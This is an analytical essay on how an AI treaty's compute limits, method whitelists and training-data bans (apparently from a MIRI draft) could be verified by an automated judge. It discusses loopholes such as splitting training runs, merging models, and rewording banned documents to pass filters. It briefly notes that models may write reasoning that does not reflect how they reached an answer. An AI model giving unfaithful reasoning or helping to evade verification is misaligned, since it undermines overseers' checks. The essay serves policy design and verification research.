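The AI Act applies its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to a model's cumulative compute, while the MIRI draft applies its limits to each training run. Suppose a developer post-trains an existing model ten times, using 9 × 10²² FLOP each time. No run exceeds the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP, but together the runs use nine times that amount. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, but a judge asked whether each run exceeds the limit would have to answer no every time.

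The parties could fix this by adding up all the training compute that contributed to a model's weights. They would probably have to start counting when the agreement enters into force, because 50 to 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues.

The draft would also need to specify which models its post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP covers. It defines post-training as any training after a model's initial training, but the commentary says the limit is meant for models that predate the agreement. A new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP of initial training and 2 × 10²³ of post-training would break the limit as written, even though its total of 7 × 10²³ is below 10²⁴.

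Under a different EU rule, a company that modifies someone else's model may take on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. This is a sensible way to decide who is responsible for a model, but it would make a poor treaty limit because the largest models would get the largest allowance. The limit would be 3.22 × 10²³ FLOP for a model trained with 9.66 × 10²³ FLOP, and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

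Merging can also hide the scale of training. Two laboratories might start from copies of the same model, post-train them on different data with 6 × 10²² FLOP each, and average the resulting weights, which takes well under a trillion operations for a model with 70 billion weights. The merged model contains the results of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP of post-training, more than the draft allows in one run, although each laboratory stayed below the limit. A rule that adds up the training behind a model's weights would count both laboratories' training, provided the evidence file has records from both.

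In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The EU counts the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total, along with the compute used for distillation (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). If a treaty banned models above 10²⁴ FLOP and used the same rule, it would prohibit every model, however small, distilled from one above the limit.

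The MIRI draft has the opposite problem if its limits apply only to the new model's training. A developer may use up to 10²³ FLOP to fine-tune an old model, but training a new model on the old one's outputs appears to count as initial training, which has a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The parties could close this gap by applying the lower limit to any model that learns mainly from the outputs of an older model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. They would have to define "mainly", perhaps as a share of the training tokens.

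### Reinforcement learning and the border with inference

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, called rollouts, at a task. A scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Generating rollouts is inference, the ordinary use of a model to produce output, but it is also an essential part of training.

The judge's verdict can depend on whether the compute used to generate rollouts counts toward the limit. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of rollouts, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Generation takes about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP and the weight updates take 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. The run is below the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP if only the updates count, but well above it if the rollouts count too. The MIRI draft lists reinforcement learning as a kind of training run, which suggests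 that both should count. Under the EU wording, it is less clear whether the discarded rollouts "directly" contribute to the updates.

It's harder to decide whether to count the computation when a model answers customers' questions for a year and its developer later trains a new model on the best answers. The computation was ordinary inference at the time. A rule based on its original purpose would make the judge guess what the developer intended. Counting the computation used to generate every machine-written token in the training data would avoid this, but it would also raise the total for developers who used machine-written text that others had published.

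A narrower rule would count generation only if the developer or a partner ran the model that produced the text. A judge could apply it by matching the training data against the developer's output logs. This would miss attempts the developer discarded, so rollouts would need a separate rule that counts every token generated within a reinforcement-learning job, used or not. Both rules are formal criteria once the parties have defined "partner" and "job".

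### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for numerical limits. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. The limit was clear, but for much of the next sixteen years the two governments had no agreed way to measure yields.

Each side had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves recorded far away. The magnitude of the waves is roughly m = a + b log₁₀ Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons and a depends on the rock. American seismologists knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep below the test site absorbs much of the signal. The older, colder rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs less. An explosion there produced stronger waves than an equal one in Nevada, so a formula based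 on Nevada overstated its yield.

A small error in *a* has a large effect on the estimated yield. If *b* is 0.75 and *a* is wrong by 0.2, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85. A legal test of 100 kilotons would then look like an illegal test of 185 kilotons.

In the 1980s the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably violated the limit. Many seismologists disagreed, arguing that the tests were consistent with the treaty once the estimates accounted for the geology. Geological data and yields from past tests would have helped settle the matter, but the treaty provided for their exchange only after ratification, and the United States had not ratified it.

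The two governments made progress by measuring explosions together. In 1988 American and Soviet teams measured one in Nevada and another at Semipalatinsk. They buried cables close to each explosion, estimated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed them, and compared the results with seismic estimates. A new protocol in 1990 provided for on-site measurement of larger explosions, and the treaty entered into force that December.

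The parties to an AI treaty could do the same before the limits apply, by training a small model together, counting the operations by both methods, and measuring how far the results differ on each side's chips. This would expose a constant error like the one in the seismic formula, which could never be found by repeating measurements with the same method.

### How wide the margin should be

Calibration reduces error but doesn't eliminate it, so the verdict question needs a margin. If an estimate E may be off by up to a fraction r in either direction, the true total is between (1 − r)E and (1 + r)E. The judge should answer "above" a limit L only if (1 − r)E is greater than L, and "not above" only if (1 + r)E is at most L. Otherwise it should return "undetermined".

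EU guidance accepts any estimation method with an overall error of at most 30 percent of the reported figure, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the answer would be undetermined for any estimate between 7.7 × 10²³ and 1.43 × 10²⁴. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the true total could be anywhere from 6.8 × 10²³ to 1.26 × 10²⁴. That margin may be tolerable for a threshold that triggers extra paperwork, but it's too wide for a ban.

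| Error in the estimate | Undetermined range (FLOP) | Verdict on 9.66 × 10²³ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 7.69 × 10²³ to 1.43 × 10²⁴ | Undetermined |
| 5 percent | 9.52 × 10²³ to 1.053 × 10²⁴ | Undetermined |
| 3 percent | 9.71 × 10²³ to 1.031 × 10²⁴ | Not above |

A narrower error margin settles more cases, but an answer of "undetermined" then reveals more about the developer's training compute. With an error of 3 percent, the inspecting party learns from that answer that the estimate is within a range whose top is only 6 percent above the bottom. With an error of 30 percent, the top is 86 percent above the bottom. A developer can avoid this disclosure by planning a run that stays below the whole range, and the MIRI draft already requires a compute estimate before training starts.

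The parties also have to agree on the consequences of an "undetermined" answer. If it has no consequences, developers can aim for the upper end of the range, which raises the effective limit to 1.43 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30 percent error. If it counts as a violation, the effective limit falls to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The negotiators of the 1974 treaty agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, which in effect allowed a small margin for uncertainty about a test's yield.

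How much uncertainty to accept is a political decision. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, in which Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept and did not come from seismology.

A margin can allow for measurement error, but not for an unclear counting rule. In the example, the disputed synthetic data accounts for 5 percent of the total compute, but another developer might use more compute to generate data than to train the model. A margin that covered such cases would be too wide to be useful, so the parties have to settle the counting rule first.

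### What a compute total leaves out

The main objection to compute limits is that the amount of compute used to train a model is a poor guide to what kind of model it is or how people will use it. One run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP might produce a translation system and another a model that helps to design weapons, but a judge checking only compute would give both the same verdict.

The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, and allows exceptions both above and below its compute threshold. For example, it does not class a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to play chess or predict the weather as general-purpose. The MIRI draft has no automatic exception for such models, but its technical body can authorise runs above its limit for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. A judge would therefore have to check a run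 against a list of authorisations before reporting a violation.

A limit can also miss dangerous developments below it. Daley points out that a model can gain new capabilities by doing more computation when it answers a question, without a new training run. More efficient algorithms can let a permitted run produce a model as capable as those the limit was meant to prevent, so the parties would have to revise the limit over time.

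Daley still defends verifying training compute in the near term. A large run needs many chips, a lot of power and considerable coordination, and it can produce evidence before the model is finished. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. A compute limit caps the size of a run whatever its purpose, and a judge can check the planned total before training begins.

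## Bans on architectures, training methods and research

A compute limit does not stop developers from getting more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model of a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today. The MIRI draft allows runs below 10²² FLOP without oversight. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. The draft therefore restricts methods and research as well as the size of runs. Scher and colleagues describe restrictions on research as controversial and normally a bad idea, but they expect capabilities to keep rising if an agreement limits only computing power.

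An architecture is the layout of a model's calculations, and a training method is a procedure for setting its weights. The draft's definition of methods covers both, along with the selection of data and the division of work among chips. It leaves out prompting, which doesn't change the weights.

Negotiators can list the methods they forbid, list the ones they permit, or describe the effect they want to prevent.

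| Wording | Verdict question | What the judge must recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden list | Does the training code use any method on the list? | Each listed method, however the developer has written it |
| Whitelist | Does every part of the code that affects the weights implement a method on the list? | A listed method behind every such part |
| Effect | Would this method produce a more capable model than the same run without it? | The outcome of a run that may never have taken place |

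Each question should also specify which version of the list applies, because the draft's technical body can change the whitelist and the boundaries of restricted research. In an emergency, its director can change those boundaries immediately for up to thirty days. The fairest version to use is probably the one in force when inspectors approved the run.

### Forbidden lists

A list of banned methods works best when each method leaves a clear trace. The earlier version of the draft, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, restricts research into "distributed or decentralized training methods". These let a developer train one model on machines in different places, and Scher and Thiergart list advances in them among the core difficulties of verification. But engineers also use "distributed" for ordinary training on several machines in one room, and every large run requires that. A better verdict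 question would be whether machines at different sites exchanged weights or weight updates during the run. A program could answer that from complete network logs, once the parties have defined "site".

The later version covers only distributed methods that "would enable ASI development outside of monitored facilities" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). This wording does not cover the machines in one room, but a judge would have to forecast what a method will enable.

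The earlier version also restricts research into AI "paradigms beyond machine learning", because a ban on machine learning alone could encourage researchers to pursue approaches that fall outside the definition. But a judge applying the text literally would have to flag research on a program that plans delivery routes with hand-written rules, since the program isn't machine learning but counts as AI under the draft's definition because its task requires planning. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers. Their later version covers other paradigms only where the research would materially advance toward superintelligence.

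Neither version prohibits a specific architecture, but a treaty could. Suppose the parties wanted to ban models whose reasoning people cannot read. Many current models write out intermediate steps in words before they answer, but a developer could build one that passes long lists of numbers from step to step instead. The clause "no model may carry information between steps except as text" would ban every transformer, because a transformer producing a new word also uses numbers it stored while processing the earlier ones.

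In a standard transformer, the numbers computed inside the model only move upward through the layers, and information returns from the top layer to the bottom only through the word the model has just chosen. The question for the judge could therefore be whether any layer's output feeds into the same layer or a lower one at a later step, except through the chosen word. A program can trace this in the declared code. The parties would still have to decide how to treat architectures that keep a running memory inside a layer. A "no" also wouldn't show that the model's reasoning is readable, since the model may learn to write words that don't reflect how it reached its answer. Whether it does depends on the trained weights, which this question doesn't cover.

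The main weakness of a list of banned methods is that it permits every method nobody has thought of yet. If the judge answered separately for each method on a list of forty, its answers would also reveal much of a developer's approach, so it should give one answer for the whole list.

### Whitelists

A whitelist instead prohibits new methods until someone adds them to it. The later version of the draft applies a whitelist to all training runs above 10²² FLOP, but lets the technical body decide what goes on it.

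The whitelist also helps enforce the research ban. Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method in training code as evidence that restricted research had taken place, so inspectors could examine the code instead of having to establish what researchers did. This check detects the research only if someone uses the result in a declared run above the threshold.

A judge has to account for far more of the code under a whitelist than under a forbidden list. Suppose a developer's code has 30 relevant parts, all permitted, and the judge recognises a permitted part 98 percent of the time. If its errors are independent, it will clear the code only 55 percent of the time, so nearly half of honest developers would get a wrong verdict.

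The developer can simplify the task by submitting a map that assigns each part of the code to an entry on the list. The judge then checks 30 specific claims instead of searching the whole list for each part. It should also check that the map covers all the code, and return "undetermined" if it can't confirm a claim.

Some parts will be hard to classify even with a map. For example, a data loader that picks the most instructive examples first affects what the model learns, even though data loading doesn't look like a training method. The draft lists data curation as a training method, so the whitelist would need entries for it.

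### Descriptions by effect

The earlier version restricts improvements that "would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". This wording covers methods nobody has invented yet, but applying it depends on how the model would have turned out without the improvement. Read literally, it also covers almost any useful change, including a data loader fix that saves 1 percent of training time.

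The later version is narrower. It restricts improvements in training general-purpose systems that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the computing resources required, but it gives no numerical threshold for "significantly" or "dramatically". It exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, if that research doesn't advance general capabilities toward superintelligence. Both the restriction and the exemption therefore depend on the research's effects.

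The parties could replace the counterfactual with an experiment. They would train one model with the new method and another with a reference method, then compare how many operations each needs to reach the same score on an agreed test. If the reference method takes 10²¹ FLOP and the new one takes 7 × 10²⁰, the reference method needs 1.43 times as many operations. The judge would then answer whether this ratio exceeds an agreed threshold, perhaps 2.

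Ten methods that each save a factor of 1.1 would pass this test one at a time, but together they could save a factor of 2.6. The reference should therefore stay fixed from the day the agreement enters into force. Scale is a harder problem, because a method may help only in runs much larger than the trial. The trial is also the kind of research the clause restricts, so the technical body would have to authorise or run it.

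Effect wording is more useful as an instruction to the people who write the lists. The draft sets up a Research Controls division to interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions about borderline work, and sort restricted research into "controlled", which may continue under monitoring, and "prohibited". Scher and colleagues compare the division to the American agency that decides day to day which nuclear information is secret. Once such a body has listed a method, the judge no longer has to predict its effects.

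### The same method in different code

Lists create their own problem because a method has no fixed form in code. A developer can rename every variable, reorder the calculations or switch programming languages, and the code will still implement the same method. Yet changing a single line can create a new method.

A judge can't tell from the size of a code change whether it changes the training method, because that depends on the surrounding code. Adam, for example, is one of the most common optimisers, the rules by which training adjusts the weights. It scales each adjustment by a running measure of how large recent ones were. Developers often add weight decay, a small pull on every weight toward zero. Adding the pull before the scaling gives Adam in its original form. Moving it after the scaling gives AdamW, which researchers regard as a separate method. In plain gradient descent, which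 has no such scaling, both orders give the same result.

Equivalence checking is the task of deciding whether two programs always give the same output. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 language models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. The models saw the code and had to answer yes or no. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

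The pairs most like AI training code were programs for graphics chips. Li and colleagues made equivalent pairs with a compiler that reorganises a calculation so that it runs faster, such as by splitting it into blocks that fit into fast memory. O3-mini recognised only 27.5 percent of these pairs as equivalent, and DeepSeek-R1 28 percent. Both were right on at least 90 percent of the non-equivalent pairs, but those came from different calculations and were probably easier. A whitelist judge with this record would reject most developers who had only optimised a permitted method.

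The models could also miss a real difference. O3-mini correctly judged that two programs for multiplying a matrix by a vector were equivalent, although one works in blocks. The researchers then deleted an instruction that makes faster parts of the chip wait for slower ones. Without it, the result can be wrong, but o3-mini still called the programs equivalent. It corrected itself only after a hint about the missing instruction.

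More recently, *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on solutions that people had written independently for 500 programming contest problems, in C++, Java and Python. It counted two solutions as equivalent if both passed all the contest's tests, and as non-equivalent if only one did. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, correctly judging 80 to 85 percent of the equivalent pairs and 83 to 93 percent of the others, depending on the languages.

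It was much less reliable on harder problems. Between the easiest and hardest problems, the share of non-equivalent pairs it accepted rose from 5.5 to 33.3 percent, while the share of equivalent pairs it accepted fell from 83 to 54.2 percent. When Sun and colleagues gave it 900 pairs three times each, its answers were also inconsistent, changing between runs for 18 percent of the pairs.

These figures probably understate what a current judge could do, since o4-mini dates from early 2025. Sun and colleagues tried two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only on 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly got wrong. Both newer models solved 19 of them, and all three models failed on 24. Because of how the pairs were selected, these results don't measure the newer models' overall accuracy, but they do suggest that using several models as judges would not remove every error, since the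 models share some.

Because the judge's answers can vary between runs, an inspected party that may request a new run after an unfavourable verdict could get a different answer by chance. The parties should fix the number of runs beforehand, accept a yes or no only if the runs agree, and otherwise record the result as "undetermined".

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A better model would make fewer mistakes, but Rice's theorem limits any checker. The theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

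The proof relies on a result Alan Turing proved in 1936: no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program computes standard attention, the step that compares tokens. For any program P, one could write a second program that runs P to the end and then computes standard attention. The second program computes attention only if P stops, so the checker would reveal whether P stops, contradicting Turing's result.

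The theorem also applies to AI models, because a model running on a computer is a procedure. So no sealed judge, however capable, can give a correct yes or no for every possible piece of code.

The theorem still allows a judge to be right about any particular file. Engineers can often prove that two given programs are equivalent, and an automatic tool proved this for some of the equivalent pairs in EquiBench. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the text, such as whether a file matches an approved one. It also allows a checker that is right whenever it answers yes or no and returns "undetermined" for everything else.

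Declared training code is finite, and the parties can require it to stop after a fixed number of steps on a machine with fixed memory. In principle, trying every input would check such a program completely. This is infeasible in practice, because a text of 4,096 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10²⁰⁴⁸⁰ forms.

The parties can avoid much of the difficulty by restricting how developers write training programs. They could require the programs to consist of approved building blocks and forbid them from loading further code while they run. The judge would then compare blocks and connections, which is far easier than analysing arbitrary programs. An inspected party that wants to use its own block could submit a formal proof that the block is equivalent to an approved one. A simple program can check such a proof, even if finding it took months.

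### A worked example: standard attention

Suppose the whitelist permits "standard attention" and the submitted code contains a memory-saving variant. For each token, attention gives every token it looks at a score, turns the scores into positive weights, and takes a weighted average of lists of numbers that represent those tokens. In the usual notation, the output is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where QKᵀ is the table of scores, d is the length of the lists being compared, softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and V holds the values to average.

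A simple program stores the whole table of attention scores before averaging anything. A 70-billion-parameter model might make 64 such tables in each layer. For a text of 4,096 tokens, one layer's tables contain about 1.07 billion scores and take up 2.1 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. Memory-saving programs, of which FlashAttention is the best known, work through each table in blocks and keep only running totals.

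For example, three tokens might have weights in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 and values of 10, 20 and 30. The simple program calculates (10 + 40 + 120) / (1 + 2 + 4), or about 24.3. The variant processes the first two tokens, stores their weighted sum of 50 and total weight of 3, and discards their individual weights and values. It then adds the third token and gets the same result, (50 + 120) / (3 + 4). In a real program the last digits may differ, because computers round after each step and the two programs add numbers in a different order.

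Whether the variant is permitted depends on how the whitelist defines standard attention.

| Definition | Verdict question | Answer for the variant |
|---|---|---|
| An approved file | Does the code's hash match the file on the list? | No |
| A procedure | Does the code store the full table of scores before averaging? | No |
| An exact result | Is the output identical to the reference program's in every digit? | Usually no |
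| A formula | Does the code compute the listed formula, apart from rounding? | Yes |
| A formula without efficiency gains | Does the code compute the formula and use at least as much memory as the reference program? | No |

The formula is probably the best definition if the aim is to prevent more capable models, because the variant leaves the model's results practically unchanged. The variant doesn't weaken the compute limit either, because it performs slightly more operations, recalculating scores during the backward pass instead of storing them. But it also runs faster and makes it practical to train on longer texts, so parties worried about efficiency may want to list it separately, a choice the judge can't make for them.

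To apply the formula definition, the parties could run the code and the reference program on random inputs and check that the outputs agree within a set tolerance. Tests that use only short texts could miss a difference. In a variant called sliding-window attention, for example, each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, say 1,024, so the output matches standard attention until the text exceeds that length. The tests should therefore include the longest texts used in the run, and the judge should also read the code for limits and special cases.

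### What a whitelist costs legitimate research

The whitelist would affect small research groups as well as the largest companies. Sixteen H100s can reach its threshold in about a week, so a university group with a small cluster might need approval to try a new optimiser. That group might be trying to make models easier to understand, which is research the drafters presumably want. The draft makes exceptions to its rules on a run's size and approval, including one for safety evaluations, but the paragraph on the whitelist contains none.

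Approval could be slow. Under the earlier version of the draft, a reported run could go ahead if the agency didn't respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline. The later version requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Either government can also veto a change to the whitelist, so it could keep a harmless method off the list because its own companies don't use it.

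To get a method listed, a developer would have to explain it to the technical body, which must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. This could discourage a company from seeking approval for a method that gives it an advantage, even if the method is safe. A sealed judge would help when only the implementation is secret. For example, a developer with an unusually fast version of standard attention could have the judge confirm that it computes the listed formula, without revealing the implementation to anyone. The judge can't help with a new method, because the people deciding whether to list it need to know what it is.

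### Research that leaves no training code

Most of the research ban covers activities that never lead to a training run above the threshold. Article VIII forbids states from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Two people discussing an algorithm at a whiteboard may leave no file, so Article IX relies on interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment, and auditors placed inside high-risk organisations.

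Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, but concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

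A sealed judge could do a small part of this work. If a laboratory keeps its research proposals confidential, the judge could report whether any proposal the laboratory submits describes a method on the forbidden list. Language models are better suited to searching documents for named methods than to deciding whether two programs are equivalent. But the laboratory chooses which proposals to submit, so auditors and whistleblowers would still have to find the ones it leaves out.

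## Bans on training data

Besides limiting the size and methods of training runs, a treaty could ban particular training data, such as laboratory results that show which mutations help a virus spread. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026) argues that the capabilities of biological models depend heavily on such data. ESM3, a model of proteins, did substantially worse on tasks involving viruses when its training data contained no viral proteins. Evo 2, a model of genomes, showed a similar drop when trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

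A sealed judge could search the training data for a specific file, a near copy of that file, any document in a banned category, or any document derived from banned material or from another model's outputs. Each of these searches is harder than the one before.

### Exact files and near copies

To find exact copies of banned files, a program computes the hash of every document in the training corpus and compares it with a list of the banned files' hashes. The parties can share that list without circulating the dangerous files. The judge needs the whole corpus as it was before the developer cut the documents into pieces for training. A match is almost certainly genuine, because with 10 billion documents, 1,000 banned files and 256-bit hashes, the chance of even one accidental match is about 1 in 10⁶⁴.

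A "no" is much weaker evidence, because changing one character of a text changes its hash. This can happen innocently, since two programs that extract the text of the same scientific paper often produce different line breaks or symbols.

Identifying near copies requires a measure of similarity. A program can list every run of five consecutive words in two documents, then divide the number of runs they share by the number that appear in either document. The parties might count any pair that scores above 0.8 as copies. This is a formal criterion and needs no margin, because the program calculates the similarity exactly.

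It is also easy to evade. A document of 1,000 words has 996 such runs. Changing one word in every twenty replaces 250 of them with new ones, so the similarity falls to 746/1,246, or about 0.60, though a reader would still recognise the text at once.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran an exhaustive search of this kind on about 9 terabytes of training data for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. To find test documents that the model had never seen, they discarded 156 candidates that shared a passage of at least 40 words with the training data. This suggests that a judge could search a large corpus exhaustively. But Banaei and colleagues warn that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain, and replacing one word in twenty would defeat the search too. The 40-word rule can also produce false alarms, for example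 when a harmless review quotes a paragraph from a banned paper.

### Banned categories

A list of banned files covers only the files that someone has already found. A ban on all data about making pathogens more dangerous would cover the rest, but applying it requires judgment. For example, a paper on how a virus enters human cells may help both vaccine developers and people who want to build a weapon.

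In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield and colleagues propose settling some of these cases in advance by sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. They would apply controls only to new data on viruses, especially data that connect a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, how severe a disease it causes or how well it evades immunity. Access would depend on the level, much as some health databases already restrict access to patient records.

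In an interview with Lawfare, two of the people who wrote the proposal discussed the difficulty of basing the levels on capabilities instead of a list of pathogens. A list is a formal criterion, but it covers harmless data about the listed viruses and misses dangerous data about others. A definition based on capabilities matches the danger more closely, but someone has to interpret it.

If experts assign a level to data when a laboratory produces it, the judge only has to search the training corpus for exact or near copies of files registered at the banned levels. This doesn't help with older papers and web pages, which have no level.

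Tiers can also apply to finished tools. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes access rules based on the tool's risk and the user's legitimacy. A judge would check compliance with those rules using access records, not training data.

### Experiments with filters

For documents without a level, the judge needs a filter, which is a program or model that scores each document and flags those above a threshold. Two experiments in 2025 used filters to remove dangerous material before training.

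In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents on topics related to biological weapons. They used another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on these topics, and kept 6,178 of the terms. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.4 percent of the main corpus. A more selective version removed only those documents that a small classifier then flagged for removal.

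On labelled test documents, the list of terms caught 98 percent of the sensitive ones, but only 44 to 58 percent of its flags were correct. At 44 percent, it would also have flagged about 69 percent of the harmless documents. Most of these were hard cases, such as general biology papers and web pages known to contain listed terms. On the main corpus, the same list flagged 8.4 percent of all documents, so a filter's false-alarm rate is of little use to the parties until they know what kind of documents it will scan.

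The strong filter reduced the model's score on multiple-choice questions about sensitive biology from 43 to 35 percent, where guessing would give 25. When the model had to rate each answer separately, which is harder, its score fell from 36 to 24 percent, about the level of guessing. The average score on general tests hardly changed. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on papers about the sensitive topics.

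However, the models could answer such questions well when the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper. A ban on training data therefore wouldn't stop people from giving a model the same material later. O'Brien and colleagues also used a benchmark of fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and did not try to define where a real ban should begin.

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six classifiers for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions on what to flag. It scored 0.96 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Because it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, Anthropic used a much smaller model that scored 0.94.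 Filtering reduced the trained model's accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, which removed a third of its advantage over guessing.

Chen and colleagues also tried adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step after the small model. The trained model's accuracy on harmful questions rose slightly, even though Claude had done best in the classifier test. They suspect that the test documents, which a model had written, were too different from real training data. Parties choosing a filter for a treaty should therefore test it on real documents, and preferably also check its effect on a trained model.

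The parties also have to decide how much text a developer must remove when a filter finds something. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that filters individual tokens, so a developer can remove a dangerous passage and keep the rest of the document. In a test that treated medicine as the unwanted subject, filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters needed about 7,000 times as much compute as unfiltered ones to reach the same performance in medicine. The effect was greater for larger models. If a treaty allowed this method, a judge asked about whole documents would wrongly find a violation by a developer who had removed only the dangerous passages.

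### A corpus of 10 billion documents

Suppose a training corpus has 10 billion documents, of which 1,000 are banned. The judge has a filter that catches 98 percent of banned documents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. It flags 980 banned documents and about 10 million permitted ones. Checking each flagged document for one minute would take a person about 83 years of full-time work.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless documents flagged | Flags per banned document found |
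|---|---|---|
| 8.4 percent | 840 million | About 860,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 10 million | About 10,000 |
| 0.00001 percent | 1,000 | About 2 |

The judge can't tell from the number of flags whether the corpus contains banned documents, because a clean corpus would also produce about 10 million. That number would vary by chance by about 3,200 between corpora, more than the 980 flags the banned documents add. A second filter that wrongly passed on only 1 percent of the harmless documents flagged would still leave 100,000 to check.

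A random sample does no better. If the judge reads 1 million documents and never makes a mistake, its chance of finding at least one banned document is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5 percent.

If a corpus of 10 billion documents contains 1,000 banned ones, a judge that reads documents at random would have to read about 30 million to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If it reads 1 million and finds none, it can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the corpus contains fewer than about 30,000 banned documents.

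"Does the corpus contain any banned document?" is a poor verdict question for a large corpus, because an honest judge would almost always have to answer "undetermined" unless it happened to find one.

### Asking about the filter instead

A better question is "Did the developer run the agreed filter on all the data and remove every item it flagged?" The judge can test this by running the filter again on the training corpus. If the developer complied, the filter should flag nothing. Nobody has to decide whether a particular document is dangerous, because the parties made that decision when they chose the filter.

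The treaty parties need to specify the exact version of the filter and its threshold. In the Deep Ignorance experiment, raising the classifier's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5 reduced the share of documents removed from the final stage of training data from about 5 percent to 2 percent. Rounding differences between machines could also push a document's score just over the threshold, so the judge should ignore scores that exceed the threshold by less than an agreed tolerance.

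Random sampling works much better for this question. Suppose the developer forgot to filter 1 percent of the 10-billion-document corpus. If the filter has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, about 100,000 documents that it would flag remain in the corpus. A random sample of 1 million documents should contain about ten of them, and the chance that it contains none is less than 1 in 20,000. The false alarms that made the original question unanswerable therefore help to show that the developer skipped a step.

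Checking only a sample would usually miss a developer who filters everything and then puts the 1,000 banned documents back. Catching this requires running the filter on every document, which would flag 980 of the banned documents and almost nothing else. O'Brien and colleagues needed 1.5 days on 80 H100s to filter about 500 million documents, so 10 billion would take about a month at the same speed.

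A developer with a copy of the filter could also reword banned documents until they pass. Keeping the filter secret would prevent this, but then honest developers couldn't use it to clean their data before training. It is probably more practical to publish the filter and accept that the verdict covers only whether the developer ran it properly. The treaty should then define the obligation the same way, so that a developer who ran the filter properly isn't in violation if the filter missed 20 documents.

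The verdict is also reliable only if the corpus is the one the developer actually used. According to Baker and colleagues, one problem researchers still have to solve is how to test for data designed to fool a partial rerun of training.

### Derived data and distillation

A ban on derived data is harder to apply because a document's text may contain no trace of its origin. The judge would need a record for each document stating where the developer obtained it and, if a model wrote it, which model and from what material. It could then trace these records back to check for a banned source. If a record is missing, the judge should answer "undetermined".

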